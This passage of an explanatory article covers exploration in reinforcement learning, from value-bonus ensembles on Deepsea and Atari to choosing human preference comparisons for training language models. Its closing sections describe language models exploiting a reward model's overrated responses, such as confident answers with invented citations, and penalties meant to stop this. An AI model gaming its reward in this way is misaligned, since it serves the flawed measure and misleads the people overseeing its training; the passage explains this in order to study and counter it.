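All the terms in between cancel. If the values of $f_i$ are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the total approaches $f_i(s_0,a_0)$. If the episode ends, the final step has no later value to subtract, so the total is exactly $f_i(s_0,a_0)$. For example, if $f_i$ is 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2 at the three steps of an episode and $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards are −0.22, 0.98 and −0.2. Their discounted total is $-0.22+0.882-0.162=0.5$, the value at the first step.

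This reward also passes errors back to earlier steps. If $\hat f_i$ learns its target exactly, its error at one step is $\gamma$ times its error at the next. If the errors for both actions are 1 at position 13 of the chain and $\gamma=0.9$, the error for the correct action is 0.9 at position 12 and 0.28 at position 1. The wrong actions end the episode, so their errors can fall to zero, and the bonus is then larger along the correct route.

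The next action $a'$ in the constructed reward is the one with the highest value under $q$, without the bonus. If the agent has thoroughly learned that action and has never tried the other, the error carried back through $a'$ is zero. VBE can still encourage the untried action once the agent reaches the next state, but the bonus for that action doesn't help the agent get there.

Random prior functions use nearly the same reward. If a member's value is $f+cp$, where $p$ is the fixed prior, then for a fixed policy, training $f$ is equivalent to adding $-c\,[p(s,a)-\gamma p(s',a')]$ to the real reward. Wahab and colleagues point out that this added term is their constructed reward, scaled and with the sign reversed. Once training is complete, the part of $f$ learned from this term cancels the prior. Increasing $c$ makes the training targets for $f$ more variable, whereas in VBE $c$ affects only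 the choice of action.

At each step, VBE updates only $q$ and one randomly chosen predictor, which takes about twice as much computation as Double DQN but much less than training a full ensemble. Each predictor has the same form as its random target, so its error can in principle fall to zero. Wahab and colleagues saw the bonuses disappear in all their experiments, but they know of no theorem that guarantees this while the agent's policy is changing.

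### How well does first-visit optimism work?

The clearest test used Deepsea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses to go left or right. To reach the far corner, it has to go right every time. Wahab and colleagues removed the rewards and counted how many different squares each agent visited in 10,000 episodes.

VBE needed only one random function to visit every reachable square on all the grids, including all 1,275 on the grid of size 50. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors covered the grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones, even with 20 members. Agents that used RND or Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses (ACB) as intrinsic rewards covered much less. A version of VBE that trained its predictors directly on the random functions did better than those two but failed to cover the grid, as we would expect if its bonuses faded before the agent had explored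 what came next.

With rewards restored, VBE learned fastest and had the best final performance on Deepsea and three other classic problems. The researchers chose the best ensemble size and bonus scale for each method on each problem. They found that River Swim, a problem about swimming upstream towards a reward, accidentally favoured bootstrapped DQN. Randomly initialised networks tended to give higher values to larger inputs, and the better reward was at the end with the larger input. The researchers reversed the input to remove this advantage.

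A similar accident complicates the comparison with RND and ACB. On Deepsea, both methods outperformed VBE when their training targets assumed that the agent would also include the bonus when choosing later actions. Wahab and colleagues traced this to a constant in the network's last layer, which kept growing during training and raised the estimated value of every action, including untried ones. Although this first-visit optimism was unintended, the result still shows that VBE's lead over RND and ACB depended on how the researchers trained them.

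The Atari evidence is much weaker. Wahab and colleagues ran each method three times on six games, for 25 million steps per run, and used the same bonus scale throughout. VBE did better than bootstrapped DQN in all six games, but it had no consistent advantage over the methods with intrinsic rewards:

| Game | VBE compared with RND and ACB |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Similar to RND; ACB slightly better towards the end |
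| Pong | Similar to RND; ACB learned early but did not reach the best policy |
| Qbert | Similar to RND; ACB settled on a worse policy |
| Pitfall | RND slightly better; ACB similar |
| Gravitar | RND much better at first, then similar; ACB better later |
| Private Eye | No method did well; VBE found higher rewards more often |

Even the comparison with bootstrapped DQN doesn't isolate the benefit of optimism. The scores came from training episodes, in which one member of bootstrapped DQN acted without a vote to make up for its weaknesses. VBE trained only one main value function, which chose the actions in every episode with the help of the bonus. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from avoiding the curse of diversity. Wahab and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Breakout and Pong: bootstrapped DQN may have learned slowly because all ten of its value functions needed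 time to adjust.

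## Does ensemble disagreement help to train language models?

Much of the training of language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which resembles a contextual bandit more than an Atari game. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and a person's judgement of the response is the feedback. The next prompt doesn't depend on the last response. People usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score one, and researchers call a bandit that learns from such comparisons a contextual duelling bandit.

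A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a neural network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt a number $r(y)$, and it predicts that a person will prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$p(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} .$$

Scores of 1 and 0 give the first response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 5 and 4, because only the difference matters. The reward model is trained to make people's choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each comparison supplies at most 1 bit of information, so a learner may need thousands of them. An ensemble of reward models offers a way to pick the most useful comparisons.

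### Comparisons of video clips

This way of choosing comparisons predates its use with language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the task's reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which showed better behaviour. Several reward models, each trained on its own bootstrap resample of the answers, predicted the answers for many possible pairs, and the program selected the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. The agent meanwhile learned to maximise the average of the reward models' predicted rewards. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time.

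Christiano and colleagues found that this rule performed worse than random selection in some tasks. They describe variance as a crude substitute for the expected value of the information in an answer, which they would have preferred to measure. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024) summarises another of their tests, in which collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did badly. The experiments therefore gave clearer support for collecting comparisons throughout training than for choosing those on which the models disagree.

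*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results, including oversized batches of questions and poor uncertainty estimates. It found that whether active selection beat random selection depended on two properties of the task. One is how many comparisons it takes to learn a good reward model, because active selection can save little if a few are enough. The other is how often the agent does something informative. If the agent falls over in every clip, for example, the selection rule has no useful comparisons to choose from.

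Later work on control tasks has been more favorable to disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods. According to Zhou and Biyik, disagreement is now the most common uncertainty-based rule for neural reward models, while mutual information is the most common for small models.

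The two rules can choose different questions. Suppose two reward models estimate the chance that the first clip in a pair wins. They give 35 and 65 per cent for pair A, and 75 and 100 per cent for pair B. The variance is higher for pair A (0.023 against 0.016), but the mutual information is higher for pair B (0.14 bits against 0.07), because a single answer against the first clip in pair B would rule out the model that gave it a 100 per cent chance.

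### A hundred reward heads

Training many copies of a large language model costs too much, so the members of most reward ensembles for language share one copy, called the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the embedding. Each member has its own small network, called a head, that turns the embedding into a reward.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches 100 such heads to a reward model built from Gemma, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to a main estimate of the reward. One network has fixed random weights, as in the random prior functions of Osband and colleagues, and the other learns from the comparisons. Together, the heads add less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters, or under 450 million, whereas 100 separate copies of the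 model would need 900 billion.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Every head predicts the winner of each pair, and the program requests a label for the pair whose predicted probability varies most between heads. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between these would reveal almost nothing about which answers are right. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

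Asghari and colleagues tested four ways of collecting comparisons. The last two methods in the table update both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 prompts.

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial language model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
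| Online | The current model | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model | The most disputed pair out of 16 |

In these experiments, a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated all the human labels. The same model also evaluated the results by comparing each trained model's responses to 1,000 new prompts with those of the initial model.

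The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction reflects both disagreement and online learning, including a small constant that the researchers add to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. The information-directed method also outperformed the online method, a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of disagreement. Real people may be less consistent than the simulator, and a model that learns one judge's preferences should do well when the same judge evaluates it.

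The much larger saving that Asghari and colleagues advertise, a factor of 1,000, is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate after $n$ choices, and extended the curves until a million choices with exploration matched a billion offline. The second number is 5,000 times as many choices as they had prompts for training. Small changes in the fitted exponents $b$ also make a large difference. A gain of ten at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that the exponent for exploration is about 2.2 times the one for offline training. If it were 1.8 times, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

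### Informative pairs can be poor training examples

A second study from 2026 reached a much less favourable result for pure disagreement. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 openly available language models, then compared nine rules for choosing two of those responses. A language model judged the quality of the responses. The researchers used the resulting comparisons separately to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model with eight billion parameters through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without using a reward model.

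Their ensemble also consists of heads on a shared backbone. For each response it gives an upper and a lower bound on the reward, a multiple of the standard deviation above and below the average. These are the main rules:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted chance of winning has the widest range, and ignores quality.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for each response and takes the best, then draws again for a second response.
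- DRTS, a reversed version, takes the best response from one draw and the worst from another.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most.
- DeltaQwen uses no uncertainty and no judge. It always pairs a response from a large Qwen 3 model with one from a tiny Qwen 3 model, and assumes that the large model's response is better.

The next table gives the gain over the initial model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

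| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most disputed pair was clearly worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and its small lead for reward models was within the noise. DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000. DeltaQwen, which uses no labels, did best at fine-tuning, though its lead over DRTS came entirely from one of the four benchmarks. It fell well behind when two other fine-tuning methods replaced DPO. Random selection did much better with those methods, but only on large datasets.

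Melikidze and colleagues attribute these results to the gap in quality between the two responses. A model learns more from comparing a good answer with a bad one than from comparing two good answers that differ slightly. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two good answers because it is designed to keep regret low. Low regret would matter if users had to read the answers, but when responses are generated only for a judge to label, a bad one does no harm, so the problem is closer to active learning than to a bandit problem.

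InfoMax may also have performed worse because of the way it measures uncertainty. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and −1. Both heads give the first response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, so the variance that Asghari and colleagues use is zero. But each response's reward has a standard deviation of 1, so bounds one standard deviation either side of each average would put the chance anywhere between 27 and 95 per cent. RegCB's separate ranges have the same weakness. Melikidze and colleagues discourage heads from shifting both rewards together during training, but the bounds would still count any remaining shift as uncertainty about which response is better.

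The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trains the language model on the same pairs it labels. Asghari and colleagues label the most disputed pair to improve the reward model, then train the language model partly on other pairs, including the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. Disagreement can therefore be useful for choosing which pairs to label, even if the gap in estimated quality is used to choose pairs for training the language model. The studies also differ in their candidates, judges and measures of success, so this explanation needs a direct test.

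### Disagreement about unfinished answers

A bandit learner gets very little feedback on reasoning tasks, because a solution may contain thousands of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time) and only the final answer earns a reward. Treating each token as a separate action makes this a multi-step problem, in which the state is the prompt and everything written so far.

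Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, reward disagreement about such unfinished answers. They had first tried counting how often similar solutions occurred, but the embeddings of most solutions fell into the same few groups. Their alternative extends PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy. They give the value function $K$ heads on a shared language model, and each head $\hat V_j$ learns to predict the final reward from a random part of the data. The bonus for a partial solution $s$ is the standard deviation

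$$B(s)=\operatorname{std}\bigl\{\hat V_1(s),\dots,\hat V_K(s)\bigr\}.$$

Every head learns from the final reward itself, so the heads can't lose their differences through shared value targets.

PPO computes an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the solution turned out than the value function predicted. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a third of the advantage's size, multiply it by a weight, and add it to the advantage. With a weight of 1, an advantage of −0.3 can rise to −0.2 at most, so the bonus can't make a negative advantage positive. A drawback is that if a problem is so hard that the model fails at every attempt, and all the heads learn to predict failure, the advantage approaches zero and so does the bonus.

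The average disagreement fell steadily during training and ended lower for problems in the training set than for unfamiliar ones, as a measure of missing data should. Dai and colleagues also prove that, for linear problems, the standard deviation across heads approaches a known bonus for rarely visited states. In the proof, this standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-\zeta)/\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is the share of the data that each head receives, so it is zero when $\zeta=1$. Yet their main results with two and four heads used $\zeta=1$, where only other differences, such as random starting weights, could have made the heads disagree.

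They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MATH | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| 2 heads | 83.2 | 63.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 46.6 |
| 4 heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| 8 heads | 85.1 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 48.1 |
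| 16 heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The gain is about two points on average with four or more heads. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but their comparison of $\zeta$ values gives a rough idea of the variation. With four heads, changing $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 1 raised the AIME24 score from 18.1 to 21.5, more than the difference between PPO and 16 heads. The averages varied less, staying between 48.4 and 48.6 for both values of $\zeta$ with four or 16 heads. A small real improvement is therefore plausible, but the evidence includes only one run of ordinary PPO.

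The comparison also doesn't show that disagreement caused the improvement. The multi-head version averages its value estimates, which could help even without a bonus, much as voting helped the Atari ensembles. GRPO, which has no value function, averaged 48.2 without a bonus and 50.6 with one that needs only a single model and rewards answers to which that model assigns low probability.

### Known transitions and tools

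Text generation removes one major difficulty of multi-step learning. The learner knows what text results from adding a token, so it doesn't need a model of the environment to predict the next state. It can also return to any earlier point by copying the text up to there and writing a different continuation. Two responses to a prompt always begin from the same situation, whereas the clips that people compared for Christiano and colleagues usually began from different ones, because the robots couldn't be reset like this.

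In the chain of 20 choices, a learner with this freedom could start at position 13 and try both actions there without deep exploration. The secret sequence would still be just as hard to find, and a reasoning task where only the final answer is checked has the same structure. Such tasks are learnable because a trained language model doesn't start from random choices. If 1 per cent of its attempts succeed, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, but if one in a million succeeds, the same chance takes about three million attempts. Disagreement between value heads that haven't been trained on a success is unlikely to shorten that search.

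The advantages of text are weaker when a model acts through tools. A model that runs a program can't be sure of the output beforehand. If it works in a sealed copy of a computer system, it can at least restore an earlier state and try something else. A model that emails a customer can't predict the reply or take the message back, and the email affects every later exchange with that customer. Exploration then has the same drawbacks as the hospital's preparatory operation. Asghari and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work, and suggest adding a model that predicts later rewards. An ensemble of such models would need to maintain disagreement from one step to the next, the same problem that bootstrapped DQN faces.

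### Shared blind spots

As in the neural version of Ensemble++, heads that share a backbone can disagree only about what the backbone represents. Suppose one response cites a real court case, another cites an invented one, and the backbone gives both the same embedding. Every head then gives them equal rewards and predicts a 50 per cent chance that each is preferred. The variance is zero, so it gives no reason to request this comparison. Random prior networks don't help, because they receive the same embedding.

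Melikidze and colleagues keep the backbone frozen. Asghari and colleagues update theirs, but only through the main reward estimate, so disagreement between the heads still doesn't reflect uncertainty about the features. They suggest future research on deeper uncertainty in both the reward model and the language model. Zhou and Biyik vary a whole network's weights along a few directions instead of training separate heads. Their method matches or beats ensembles at predicting preferences, but they tested it on control tasks. Even separate copies of a language model might make the same mistakes if they all started from the same pretrained weights. Accurate models also have little room to disagree on familiar inputs.

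Disagreement in a reward ensemble can also be used as a penalty instead of an exploration bonus. A language model trained against a reward model will find responses that the reward model overrates, just as a planner picks routes with overestimated scores. To discourage this, one can subtract a multiple of the heads' standard deviation from their average reward. Suppose three heads all give response A a reward of 2, and give response B rewards of 6, 1 and 2. B has the higher average, 3 against 2, but its standard deviation is 2.2. With a multiplier of 1, B's score falls to 0.8 and the language model learns to prefer A. Melikidze and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Zhai and colleagues that penalises uncertain rewards in this way during training.

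A learner can both penalize disagreement and seek it out, as long as it does so in different decisions. It can ask a person to compare responses A and B because the heads disagree about B, and still avoid training the language model to write B until the person answers. Curiosity-Driven Exploration can't separate the two because it rewards the language model itself for reaching states where the heads disagree. But it is less likely to exploit a faulty reward, because a fixed rule checks the final answer.

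A penalty on ensemble disagreement does little to correct an error that all the heads share. If they all overrate confident answers with invented citations, the standard deviation of their scores is small and the penalty barely changes the score. New comparisons of the language model's current responses can still expose the error, even if they are chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.
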